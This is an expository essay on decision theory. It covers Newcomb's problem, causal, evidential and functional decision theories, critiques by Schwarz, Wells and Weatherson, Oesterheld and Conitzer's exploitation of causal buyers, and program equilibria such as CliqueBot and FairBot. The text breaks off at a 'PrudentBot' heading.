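An updateless agent adopts the rule with the higher average and follows it even with the million in plain view.

Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, reaches one-boxing by a similar route, after more than 25 years as a convinced two-boxer. Spohn argues that the usual graph leaves out the decision, meaning the state of mind that causes the act. Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle shows why that matters. A scientist offers $10,000 to anyone who, by midnight, intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin causes a few hours of sickness, and a brain scanner checks the intention. By noon the scan is over and drinking brings only sickness. An agent who leaves the decision until then will not drink, and so cannot genuinely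 intend to. But a decision to drink made before midnight causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking, and $10,000 is worth a few hours of sickness. A rational agent therefore decides before midnight and drinks at noon without reconsidering.

In Spohn's graph of Newcomb's problem, the decision likewise causes both the act and the prediction. But the agent may first hear about the boxes after the predictor has made its prediction. Spohn suggests that she was committed to one box all along, by being rational, and discovers this when she deliberates. Similarly, people who have never thought about whether polar bears live in Africa already have a settled view. Spohn concedes that this may be the weak part of the account. The timing is less of a problem for a program, since its code determines how it will respond before any opponent reads it.

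A twin in another room is harder to influence physically. In MacDermott and colleagues' version, both twins run the same source code, which compiles into a decision rule for each. If "changing my rule" means changing what the code physically compiles to on one machine, the twin's rule stays the same and defecting still pays $1,000 more. If it means changing what the code compiles to everywhere, the twin's rule changes too, so only this *logical* notion of causation leads to cooperation.

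| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes, million visible | Twin dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Causal** | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| **Updateless causal** | one box | one box | defect |
| **Evidential** | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| **Updateless evidential** | one box | one box | cooperate |
| **Functional** | one box | one box | cooperate |

The commenter on orthonormal's post wanted to intervene even further upstream, on the source code. If the tournament's organizers make the twin by copying X's file, changing that file changes both programs by ordinary causation. But if a stranger happened to submit the same code, changing X's file doesn't change the stranger's program. A purely causal argument for cooperation therefore depends on where the copy came from, while a functional agent cooperates in both cases.

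### Schwarz's objections

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and recommended major revisions. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he calls several of the theory's recommendations insane. Suppose a blackmailer can reliably predict how people will react. The victim can avoid ruin by paying $1 and will never be in such a position again. Functional decision theory recommends refusing, because blackmailers seldom target people who would refuse. Schwarz replies that the victim no longer has the option of not being blackmailed. He admits that neither side can prove its judgment from neutral premises.

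In another of Schwarz's cases, a man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If having children were against the theory, he would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable existence to none. Under the theory, he should therefore have children, although a causal agent in his place would not have them and would live much better.

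This case resembles Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, except that the man observes his own existence instead of a visible million. It is a serious objection to ignoring what one has observed, but a weaker one to cooperating with a twin, since MacDermott and colleagues describe a variant of functional decision theory that does take observations into account. An agent following this variant takes both boxes when they are transparent but still cooperates in the twin dilemma.

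Schwarz also thinks we don't need a new decision theory to get the benefits of cooperation, because a designer could instead build causal agents that care about others. Suppose each twin values the other's money as much as her own. With Lewis's payoffs, if the other twin cooperates, cooperating is worth $2,000,000 and defecting $1,001,000. If the other twin defects, cooperating is worth $1,001,000 and defecting $2,000. Cooperation is now strictly dominant, so a causal agent chooses it. This is a good reply if the question is how to build agents that cooperate, but it doesn't settle what two selfish agents should do. Schwarz's caring agent would also still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

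### What if the computation had a different output?

Schwarz's most damaging objection is that functional decision theory requires an agent to suppose that a function has an output, for a given input, that it does not have. That supposition is mathematically false, so anything would follow from it, as in the naive program's spurious counterfactuals.

Schwarz doubts that the agent's probabilities would still be coherent after such a supposition, because an agent who keeps believing elementary arithmetic also believes things that contradict what she is supposing. It is also unclear how far the change should spread. If the function gives one answer to the problem at hand and a different answer to another problem, changing the first answer might or might not change the second. If it does, the theory may recommend an act because of what a different act would achieve in the other problem.

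Schwarz asks why Yudkowsky and Soares don't have the agent suppose something that could be true, such as "I am the kind of agent who chooses this option". That supposition is easier to handle, but it would not by itself settle what a twin or a predictor would do.

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge the gap but consider it technical rather than philosophical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. The comparison is only partly helpful, because a mathematician doesn't yet know which supposition is impossible, whereas an agent may be able to prove what it will do and must still compare that act with the others.

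Yudkowsky and Soares's formal version of the theory assumes that the agent already has a graph showing what depends on the function's output. They call finding that graph from observation and experiment perhaps the theory's largest open problem. According to MacDermott and colleagues, an evidential agent can learn what it needs by watching how similar agents fare, but a causal agent needs an experiment in which an outsider randomly assigns acts to similar agents and no predictor could have foreseen the assignments. For the updateless causal theory, the outsider would assign decision rules instead of acts. Nobody knows of an experiment, even in principle, that would reveal the effects of changing what a piece of code computes everywhere it runs. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that updateless evidential decision theory, which needs only observations, is probably an adequate substitute.

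### Testing the opponent against other programs

We can avoid the impossible supposition by asking how the opponent responds to a *different* program, since that question has an ordinary answer. Yudkowsky and Soares considered an agent that evaluates other decision functions and imitates the best. They rejected it because a predictor forecasts what the agent's own function will do, not what the imitated function would do. Orthonormal had already tried this approach in the third post, from 2012, which partly answers the objection.

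The simplest version works like this:

1. For each option xᵢ, write a program that always outputs xᵢ.
2. Deduce what Y outputs against that program, and look up the resulting payoff to X's programmer.
3. Output the option with the highest payoff.

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills the opaque box for a program that always takes one box and leaves it empty for a program that always takes two. X compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and takes one box. It never assumes anything false about its own output.

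However, the predictor may be able to analyze those simple programs but not X, in which case it leaves the box empty, and X takes one box and gets nothing. A hostile opponent could exploit the same weakness in the Prisoner's Dilemma by responding well to the test programs and defecting against X. Orthonormal therefore made X try to prove, before acting, that Y's response to X itself gives X at least the payoff that the best test program would get. If the proof fails, X plays its part in a default Nash equilibrium.

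Even with the check, two copies of X defect against each other. Each finds that the other defects against both a constant cooperator and a constant defector, so with Lewis's payoffs the cooperator earns $0 and the defector earns $1,000. Orthonormal proposed also testing conditional programs, which deduce Y's move and respond by a fixed rule. The Prisoner's Dilemma allows four such rules: always cooperate, always defect, make the same move as Y, or make the opposite move. The matching rule should earn $1,000,000 against another copy of X. Each copy would then adopt that rule and try to prove that the other cooperates, and orthonormal argued from Löb's theorem that both proofs would succeed.

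That argument had a flaw, which orthonormal found while trying to formalize it with other researchers over the summer and explained in *Decision Theories, Part 3.5*. Suppose X plays the matching program, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates. To prove that X will cooperate, the matching program must prove that X's tests will not find something better, such as a test program that defects against it while it cooperates. An outsider can see that no test program could do this, because the matching program cooperates only if it has proved that its opponent will too. But to prove this itself, the matching program would have to prove that its own proof system never proves a falsehood, and Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove even its own consistency.

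If one side had a stronger proof system, it could analyze the other, but two copies of X have equally strong ones. In some pairs of test programs, too, neither program could prove what the two would do. This happens, for example, when a program that makes the same move as its opponent meets one that makes the opposite move, and their proof systems are equally strong. Orthonormal concluded that the approach had failed.

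*Decision Theories, Part 3.75*, a later post by Orthonormal, repaired it for the Prisoner's Dilemma by replacing the single proof system with a ladder of them. The bottom rung is Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and each higher rung adds an axiom that the rung below is consistent. On every rung, the matching program looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates, then for a proof that its opponent defects, and acts on the first proof it finds. Results that no rung can prove about itself become provable one rung up. Orthonormal also reduced the test programs to a constant defector and the matching program, which removed the pairs that could not be analyzed. With these changes, X provably defects against a constant defector, cooperates with the matching program and cooperates with its own copy.

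Commenters soon found a missing step in the proof, and one of them supplied it. The repaired program still misses some opportunities to defect safely. Orthonormal described an opponent that cooperates with X only if it can prove that X cooperates with the matching program. X cooperates with this opponent, although it could defect without losing the opponent's cooperation, which depends on how X treats the matching program.

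When two copies of the repaired program meet, each proves that the other will cooperate and then cooperates. Given the same proof, the causal program would defect, for an expected $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. But if the programmer added this dominance argument to the repaired program, both copies would contain it, and neither could prove that the other cooperates.

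## What does the causal program earn, and do its losses count against it?

The causal program already acts on the dominance argument, and pays for it both against a copy of itself and against Newcomb's predictor.

### Newcomb's problem between two programs

The original story gives the predictor no payoff, but an opponent in the tournament needs one. *Decision Theories* rewards the predictor for matching the other program's decision exactly. Suppose the predictor, P, earns one point for a match and none for a mismatch. In the table below, each cell lists X's payoff first.

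| | P fills the opaque box | P leaves it empty |
|---|---|---|
| **X takes one box** | $1,000,000, 1 | $0, 0 |
| **X takes both** | $1,001,000, 0 | $1,000, 1 |

P cannot see X's choice, so it works from X's code. One simple design for P searches for a proof that X takes one box, fills the opaque box if it finds one, and otherwise leaves the box empty. A round against the causal program then goes like this:

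1. The game gives each program the code of the game and of the other program.
2. P looks for a proof that X takes one box. X takes both whatever it deduces, because that option is strictly dominant, so a sound search finds no such proof. P leaves the box empty.
3. X takes both boxes and gets $1,000, and P gets its point.

P puts $1,000,000 in the box only if it can prove that X will take just that box, so X can't win $1,001,000 by being hard to analyze. A program that takes one box gets nothing if P can't prove that it will, so orthonormal remarked that anyone who expects to meet this predictor has every incentive to make the deduction easy.

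### What each program earns

Orthonormal also considered patching the causal program. One extra rule makes it cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma if the opponent's code is identical to its own, and another could make it take one box against the predictor. The patched program recognizes a copy by comparing the opponent's code with its own, so it doesn't need to prove anything about what the copy will do.

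The next table uses Lewis's payoffs and adds a third program, which always cooperates and always takes one box. The amounts are what the programmer collects, excluding anything a copy wins.

| Opponent | Causal program | Patched program | Constant cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Predictor** | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| **Always cooperates** | $1,001,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 |
| **Always defects** | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
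| **Exact copy** | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| **Average** | $251,000 | $750,500 | $750,000 |

The patched program earns at least as much as the causal program against each of these opponents. The constant cooperator earns $1,000 less than the causal program against each of two opponents, but $999,000 more against each of the others. With these payoffs, the constant cooperator earns more on average if predictors and copies make up more than one in a thousand of its opponents.

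Orthonormal thought the patches were justified but unenlightening, because they cover only the cases the programmer anticipated. The simplest patched program defects against a program whose code differs from its own by one space. Still, its results show that a program can do well against these other opponents without the causal program's low earnings.

### The argument from wealth

Many critics of causal decision theory think results like these show that it gives bad advice. David Lewis named their argument after the taunt "Why ain'cha rich?" Yudkowsky and Soares use a similar standard when they observe that the agents we would expect to do best take one box in Newcomb's problem and smoke in the smoking lesion problem.

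One version of the argument is that a rational agent maximizes average return, and taking one box has the higher average return if the predictor is reliable, so a rational agent takes one box. Wells objects in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* that an average calculated this way is the evidential expected value, so the argument assumes evidential decision theory. Wells finds a fairer version in an inference to the best explanation, on which one-boxers end up richer than two-boxers because they choose rationally and two-boxers don't.

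Wells offers a different explanation, that some people get a much better opportunity than others. In Wells's example, an observer fills the opaque box for people who appear to have blue eyes. Every month, a blue-eyed agent takes one box and usually makes $1,000,000, while a green-eyed agent takes both and usually makes $1,000. The blue-eyed agent is richer despite leaving $1,000 behind every month, and the green-eyed agent could not have done better. Newcomb's predictor creates the same inequality if it scans brains for a neural property that one-boxers tend to have.

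Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich?*, calls this kind of answer the two-boxers' standard response. Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, develops a causal theory on which the sign of rational choice is the wealth an agent creates in the long run, not the wealth it ends up with. The causal program looks good by that kind of standard because it takes all of the $1,000 in its room, whereas the constant one-boxer leaves behind $1,000 of the $1,001,000 in its room.

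This defense depends on what we count as available to an agent. *Newcomb University* describes a causal agent who seems to punish herself with electric shocks. A causalist can reply that every outcome typically available to agents like her involves a shock, so preferring a regular shock to a worse one is no embarrassment. An opponent can answer with a different notion of availability.

Ahmed tests the defense on the kind of example introduced by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. In these examples, a person does something for his own reasons, but a bystander was ready to make him do it if he had been about to choose otherwise. Ahmed argues that we can interpret such cases as Newcomb problems because the bystander relies on a prediction. If so, anyone who uses the defense must either accept that certain opportunities are available in Frankfurt's examples or give up the defense.

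The defense is more convincing for people than for programs. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) describes a facility where a predictor examines participants before showing them the boxes, and argues that in realistic versions the participants should take both. The examination may reveal something that has as little to do with a participant's reasoning as eye color. In the tournament, P examines the code that produces X's choice. X still can't change that code while it is running, so the defense supports X's move. But it doesn't excuse X's programmer, who could have written a program that P would have sent into the richer room.

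### When evidential reasoners end up poorer

Wells also uses the argument from wealth against evidential decision theory, in a game that gives everyone the same opportunities. A fair coin decides whether a box contains a check for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. The agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for the same box. On average, taking it for free gains $1,000 and paying for it loses $2,000.

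A predictor then forecasts whether the agent will buy the box, and sets a light according to the forecast and the contents:

| | Predicted to take it free | Predicted to buy |
|---|---|---|
| **Check** | on | coin toss |
| **Invoice** | coin toss | off |

The agent may look at the light before deciding, or pay $2,000 to decide without looking. If the predictor is never wrong, an evidential agent who looks will buy whether the light is on or off. When it is on, she reasons that buying would be a sure sign of the check, for a gain of $3,000, while taking the box for free would leave a one-in-three chance of the invoice, for an average gain of about $2,667. When it is off, taking the box for free would be a sure sign of the invoice, for a loss of $4,000, while buying would leave a one-in-three chance of the check, for an average loss of about $3,667.

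She can foresee that looking at the light would lead her to buy the box and lose $2,000 on average. If she pays the fee instead, she will take the box for free and lose only $1,000 on average, so she pays. A causal agent looks at the light, takes the box for free whatever it shows, and gains $1,000 on average. The predictor can't have caused the difference by favoring causal agents, because a coin decided what was in the box before the predictor did anything.

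An evidentialist may answer that she does worse only because she can't bind herself to look at the light and then take the box for free. Wells replies that the causal agent can't bind herself either and still earns more, so this inability doesn't explain the gap between them.

*Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, Arif Ahmed's response to Wells, argues that Wells's central example is a mixture of four possible decision problems, in each of which evidential agents do at least as well as causal ones. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, explains part of the objection. When the two agents decide whether to pay the fee, each knows which theory she will follow later, so their evidence differs and the comparison is not like for like. But Weatherson points out that the agents' evidence also differs in Newcomb's problem, where a two-boxer expects the opaque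 box to be empty and a one-boxer expects it to be full. If this kind of difference undermines Wells's argument, it also undermines the original argument from wealth.

Weatherson offers another game, which avoids the difficulty. The agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and announces "up" or "down". A demon who can't see the coin hears the announcement and guesses how it landed. The demon has already predicted, almost infallibly, what the agent would announce after each result. If this tells him nothing about the coin, or if the announcement surprises him, he guesses at random. The agent's payoffs are:

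| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads, "up"** | 40 | 400 |
| **Heads, "down"** | 0 | 0 |
| **Tails, "up"** | 40 | 28 |
| **Tails, "down"** | 0 | 44 |

After heads, every theory recommends "up". After tails, an evidential agent chooses "down". She expects 44 from "down", because the demon will have predicted it and will guess correctly, but only 34 from "up", because the demon will have predicted "up" in both cases and will be guessing at random. Choosing "up" then reveals that the coin landed heads, so she gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42. Gallow's causal theory recommends "up" after tails as well, so the demon learns nothing from the agent's choice and she averages 127.

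The evidential agent would be richer if the 400 were any positive number below 60. But that number is part of the heads half of the game, where both agents make the same choice, and it does not affect the choice after tails, where they differ. Weatherson concludes that evidentialists cannot coherently use the argument from wealth, and says that the game is not an argument against their theory. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, also denies that evidential agents' wealth in Newcomb problems vindicates evidential decision theory, because their success does not generalize.

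Weatherson's criticism doesn't apply to theories that judge a whole rule of behavior by its average result. An agent following such a theory would announce "up" every time in the game with 400 and switch to the evidential pattern if the number fell below 60. The argument from wealth fits these theories better because they recommend the rule that pays best. A causalist will reply that an agent who has seen the coin land tails can no longer benefit from the 400.

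### Is Newcomb's problem a fair test?

The causalist may also complain that the game is rigged. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) accept, as did the reader who objected to orthonormal's tournament, that every decision theory loses in some game, so we can't ask a theory to earn the most in every game.

Orthonormal's test of fairness is meant to exclude such games. According to *Decision Theories*, Newcomb's problem is fair because the outcome depends only on what the predictor's simulation of the agent does, whatever process led to that decision. An opponent that gave X its best outcome only after proving that X was a causal decision theorist would fail the test.

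Judged by its payoff table, the game against P is fair, since the payoffs depend only on the two programs' outputs. P also pursues its own payoff, as an ordinary competitor would. For Wells's blue-eyed agents, however, the contents of the box depend on something other than their choices. This weakens the analogy between eye color and the predictor's evidence, though a causalist can still say that neither a blue-eyed agent nor an agent facing the predictor controls what is in the box.

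P's way of reading code makes the answer less clear. Suppose one program takes one box by a single instruction, and another does so after a calculation P can't follow. Both produce the same output, but P fills the box only for the first. A predictor that could run every program to the end would treat them alike and pass the test completely.

This imperfection doesn't explain why the causal program earns so little. A program that always takes both boxes also gets $1,000, and any program that provably takes one box gets $1,000,000, whatever theory inspired it. Yudkowsky and Soares report James Joyce's complaint that the predictor rewards irrationality. The complaint is accurate if taking one box is irrational, but it is about which act P rewards, while orthonormal's test is about whether P singles out a way of reasoning. The causal program can therefore lose in a fair game, and its defenders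 can still deny that losing was a mistake.

### The seller's offer

In Newcomb's problem, a causal agent leaves with $1,000 more than she brought. Oesterheld and Conitzer looked for a case in which such an agent voluntarily loses money she could have kept. In their example, a seller offers two boxes, B1 and B2, at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not buy, and both buyer and seller believe the prediction is 75% accurate. The buyer has no way to randomize that the seller can't predict.

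| | Predicted B1 | Predicted B2 | Predicted no purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Buy B1** | −$1 | $2 | $2 |
| **Buy B2** | $2 | −$1 | $2 |
| **Buy neither** | $0 | $0 | $0 |

As with the Frustrater, a causal agent must value at least one of the boxes highly. Whatever the seller predicted, she filled at least one box, so the buyer's credences that B1 and B2 contain money add up to at least 1, and one of them must be a half or more. The causal expected value of buying that box is at least

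0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

so a causal agent buys a box. But whichever box she buys contains money only if the seller predicted wrongly, which happens a quarter of the time. The average buyer therefore gets

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

Buying B1 is the best option in the second column and the worst in the first, and the reverse is true of B2. No option is dominant, so the loss can't come from the rule of picking a dominant strategy. It comes from valuing each box by credences that ignore what buying the box would reveal about its contents. Once the buyer has paid, she accepts this evidence, thinks her box is probably empty, and would sell it back for less than a dollar.

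The defense that one-boxers earn more because they are offered more money is much weaker here. Every buyer faces at least one box with $3 in it and could have left with the money she brought.

Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn the average loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. A causal agent can't influence on Monday what it will do on Tuesday, so it predicts its later choice as it would predict anyone else's. It expects to buy a box and lose $0.25 on average, so it pays the $0.20. It would have lost nothing by refusing both offers. Philosophers call a set of deals that guarantees a loss a Dutch book, and they often treat an agent's willingness to accept one as a sign of irrationality.

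The seller doesn't need to be very accurate. If she predicts the buyer's choice correctly 51% of the time, she can put $2.02 in the box she predicts the buyer won't choose. The causal buyer still expects to gain at least one cent, but loses slightly more than a cent on average.

### Selling to the causal program

Now let the seller be a program, S, whose programmer receives $1 for a sale and loses whatever the sold box contains. Suppose that S can perfectly predict any choice that X makes without randomizing. Whatever S predicts, it puts money in at least one box, so X could profit if it could deduce S's move. But it can't:

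1. Suppose that X's inference module deduces which boxes S has filled.
2. X plays its best response, which is to buy a box that contains money.
3. S has predicted this purchase, so it has left that box empty.
4. The deduction is therefore false, and a valid module never proves anything false.

The module must return "unknown", and X falls back on its default Nash equilibrium. X's only equilibrium strategy is to choose a box by tossing a fair coin. S can't predict the result and can leave at most one box empty, so X averages at least $0.50 a round. A program that always refused to buy would get nothing.

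As with the Frustrater, X's profit depends on its private source of random numbers. If S could compute those numbers in advance from X's code, it would always leave the box X was going to choose empty, and X would lose $1 a round while following the same instructions.

A seller might instead fill neither box when she predicts a coin toss. This adds a column to the payoff table in which both boxes are empty. In every equilibrium of the larger game, X buys nothing and so loses no money. Oesterheld and Conitzer agree that a causal buyer may refuse such an offer because the buyer may suspect that both boxes are empty.

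They therefore suggest a seller who watches for a coin toss and removes the money if she sees one. Tossing the coin then *causes* the boxes to be empty, so a causal buyer avoids it, picks a box directly and loses as before. Such a seller would fail orthonormal's fairness test, because the result would depend on how the buyer picked a box as well as on which box it was. But outside the tournament, a seller could still behave this way.

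### What a causal buyer can reply

A causalist could say that no seller can predict a true causal agent well enough. This is hard to believe of people. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds. The claim is even harder to believe of a deterministic program whose code the seller knows. The causalist would have to say that no such program can follow causal decision theory, a response Oesterheld and Conitzer find unsatisfactory.

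Another reply is that the theory was never meant for agents who face such sellers, so testing it on them is unfair. But causalists have long treated Newcomb's problem as a case that shows their theory at its best, and the seller's offer is very similar. We would also want a theory that covers predictable agents, including computer programs.

The causalist might defend paying the $0.20 by pointing out that other sensible agents also disagree with their later selves. A causal agent facing Newcomb's problem would pay to commit herself to one box before the predictor examines her, but afterwards she takes both. An evidential agent is similarly inconsistent when both boxes are transparent. But in those cases, something happens between the two choices that changes what the agent can influence or what her act is evidence for. Nothing like that happens between Monday and Tuesday, because the seller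 made her prediction on Sunday. Even if this defense worked, it wouldn't explain the average loss from the single offer.

Other causalists revise the theory. Schwarz summarizes the "orthodox" rule that Oesterheld and Conitzer criticize as advice to buy any box if, *before* choosing, you were confident enough that you wouldn't buy it. A revised theory could let the agent's credences change while she deliberates. As she leans towards B1, she becomes more confident that B1 is empty and starts to lean towards B2. She might settle on equal credences, but each box would then seem to be worth $0.50, so she would still want to buy one.

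Solomon, in *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, combines this picture of deliberation with the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk aversion, in which an agent starts from the worst possible result and gives less weight to the chance of something better. Suppose she squares probabilities, so that a half counts as a quarter. With equal credences, each of the seller's boxes is then worth −$1 + 0.25 × $3 = −$0.25, and she declines the offer. She still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that is $1,000 better in either case.

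Risk aversion makes this buyer harder to exploit but doesn't protect her completely. A seller with 75% accuracy would have to put more than $4 in a box before she would buy it, and would then lose money on average. But a seller with 90% accuracy could put in $5. She would value each box at −$1 + 0.25 × $5 = $0.25 and buy one, losing $0.50 on average.

The cautious rule for agents without precise credences protects the buyer better. It recommends refusing the offer, just as it favors the Frustrater's envelope, but it still recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider the offer a devastating counterexample to the orthodox theory, but they regard this rule as one of the more promising repairs.

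They also discuss a causal agent who does on Tuesday whatever she would have committed herself to on Monday. She doesn't pay the $0.20 to avoid the offer, since buying nothing is better. But she still buys a box when the offer comes without a Monday decision, because there was no earlier point at which she could have committed herself.

Returning to an earlier decision can also make an agent's behavior depend on trivial events. Suppose she decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans her on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. On one interpretation, she should take one box because on Thursday she would have wanted to commit to doing so. If she hadn't had the peppermint decision to make, her first decision would have come after the scan, and she should take both boxes.

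A programmer acts before any seller or predictor reads X's code, so the programmer doesn't need a peppermint to justify going back that far. Even by causal standards, writing a program that refuses to buy is better than writing one that buys a box the seller can predict it will choose.

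## Is defection still dominant when one chooses a program instead of a move?

Game theorists call a contest like orthonormal's tournament a program game. The players submit programs instead of moves, and the programs read each other before they move. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, meaning a pair of programs where neither player could gain by submitting a different one.

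*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gave the concept its name. The paper starts from John von Neumann's point, made in the 1940s, that a program is both a list of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare. In its example, two programmers each decide whether to open their private disk space to public use. Both do better if both share than if neither does, but each does best by withholding while the other shares, which makes this a Prisoner's Dilemma.

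The idea is older. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (*Program equilibrium*, 2011) credit J. V. Howard with introducing it in 1988, and Oesterheld (*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, 2022) traces its best-known example to R. Preston McAfee in 1984.

If programmers could submit only a constant cooperator or a constant defector, choosing a program would be the same as choosing a move, and defection would be strictly dominant. Once they can submit programs that respond to the opponent's source code, the opponent's move may depend on which program a player submits, so comparing payoffs with that move held fixed no longer determines whether defection is dominant.

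### No program is dominant

The objection to orthonormal's tournament used an opponent that defects only against users of one decision theory. For any program *p*, let Y be a similar opponent that defects only against the exact text of *p*. With Lewis's payoffs, *p* earns at most $1,000 against Y, while any other program that always defects earns $1,001,000. Even if *p* always defects, a copy of it with one extra blank line earns the larger amount. A dominant program, even a weakly dominant one, would never do worse than an alternative, so *p* is not dominant. Since this holds for every *p*, no program is dominant. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses the same opponent to show that no program earns the highest possible payoff against everyone.

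In the program game, a pair of constant defectors is still a program equilibrium, because no program can earn more than $1,000 against a constant defector. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that if a pair of definite moves is a Nash equilibrium of the original game, the two constant programs that make those moves are a program equilibrium. Two copies of the causal program are also in equilibrium, since each defects whatever it reads.

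The result matters to a causal decision theorist who has to submit code. The programmer can influence the opponent's move by choosing what the opponent will read, whereas the causal program runs only after the opponent has received its text. Assuming that neither programmer sees the other's entry in advance, the programmer can't influence which program the other has submitted. The columns of the programmer's table should therefore be the opponent's possible programs. No row in that table is dominant, so the programmer has to estimate which opponents are likely, and may well conclude that the causal program is a bad entry.

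### Cooperating with an exact copy

Tennenholtz's main example is a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot. If both players submit it, the texts match and each player gets $1,000,000. If only one does, it defects, and the other player gets at most $1,000. Neither player can gain by changing programs, so mutual cooperation is a program equilibrium of a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once.

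The same device supports many other outcomes. A player's threat point is the lowest payoff the opponent can hold that player to, whatever the player does. In Lewis's dilemma it is $1,000, because the opponent can always defect and the best reply is to defect too. Tennenholtz proves that programs can sustain in equilibrium any pair of strategies that gives each player at least their threat point. Both players submit the same program, which lists the intended strategies and compares the two players' programs. If the programs match, each plays its player's listed strategy. If they differ, the submitted program plays a strategy that holds the other player to the threat point.

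Some of these equilibria are very unequal. Suppose that the common text tells player 1 to cooperate and player 2 to defect 99% of the time. The average payoffs are:

- Player 1: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $0 = $10,000
- Player 2: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,001,000 = $1,000,990

Player 1 would get at most $1,000 by submitting anything else, so this is an equilibrium too. When players choose programs, the argument that made mutual defection the only equilibrium no longer applies, but there are a great many equilibria and no obvious way to settle on one.

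The programmers also have to agree on the exact text. If they submit versions of CliqueBot that differ by one comment, each version defects against the other and both programmers get $1,000. The only best reply to each version is that version itself, so no program is a best reply to both. This is another proof that no program is dominant, and it doesn't need a spiteful opponent like Y, because both versions come from programmers who want to earn as much as possible.

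Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". A programmer could add a list of other acceptable texts, but someone would have to work out in advance which programs to include. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer also call Tennenholtz's equilibria very brittle in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*.

Orthonormal's patched program had the same weakness, so orthonormal extended it to cooperate with any opponent whose code is equivalent, even if not identical. An extra comment then no longer matters. But no algorithm can decide in every case whether two programs are equivalent, and cooperation doesn't require equivalence. Two programs might cooperate with each other but treat some third program differently, and the extended program would then defect against at least one of them.

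### A weaker test and Löb's theorem

An easier test would be for X to cooperate if it can prove that both programs will make the same move in this game. Orthonormal pointed out that, because of Löb's theorem, such a program could cooperate with one that always cooperates.

By Löb's theorem, if Peano arithmetic can prove that a statement is true if it is provable, then it can prove the statement. Let E be the statement that X and a program that always cooperates make the same move.

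1. Suppose that E is provable. X finds the proof and cooperates.
2. The constant cooperator also cooperates, so E is true.
3. Steps 1 and 2 show that if E is provable, it is true, and Peano arithmetic can carry out this reasoning.
4. By Löb's theorem, E is provable. X finds the proof, cooperates and gets $1,000,000.

X could have had $1,001,000 by defecting, since nothing it did would have changed the other program's move. The test does work against a program that always defects. If X proved E, it would cooperate and make E false, so a sound system never proves E. X therefore defects, and E is true although X cannot prove it.

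### FairBot

FairBot cooperates if it can prove in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Barasz and colleagues call a program *unexploitable* if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. FairBot is unexploitable as long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements.

Two FairBots cooperate because each finds a proof that the other will, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed. This is harder to see, since each cooperates only if it finds such a proof, and it could seem that both searches would run forever or fail. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates, and B the statement that the second does.

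1. If A is provable, the second FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, so B is true. Likewise, if B is provable, A is true.
2. If "A and B" is provable, then A and B are each provable, and by step 1 both are true.
3. Peano arithmetic can prove step 2, because it only requires reading the two programs.
4. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" is provable. Both FairBots find their proofs and cooperate.

Here, the theorem that led cousin_it's agent to a self-fulfilling proof of a bad option produces a self-fulfilling proof of a good one. Mutual defection would also fit a loose description of each program's rule. The programs cooperate instead because FairBot searches for a proof of cooperation and acts when it finds one.

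FairBot is essentially the matching rule from orthonormal's tests, submitted as a program on its own. The gap in orthonormal's original argument came from the tests surrounding that rule, and FairBot runs no tests. A pair of FairBots is a program equilibrium because anyone who defects against FairBot gets at most $1,000. Unlike CliqueBot, FairBot also cooperates with versions of itself written in other programming languages and with some that use different axioms.

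A program could avoid proofs by running its opponent and copying its move, but two such programs would run each other forever. Caspar Oesterheld's ε-grounded FairBot prevents this by cooperating outright with a small probability ε and otherwise running the opponent and copying its move. If ε is 1%, two copies go through about 100 nested runs on average before a run cooperates outright. Every run above it then copies that move, so both programs cooperate.

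The causal program defects against this opponent, which therefore cooperates 1% of the time and defects otherwise. The causal program's programmer averages

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

A two-boxer averages the same amount against a predictor that is right 99% of the time, because both opponents respond wrongly to a defector once in a hundred rounds.

### PrudentBot

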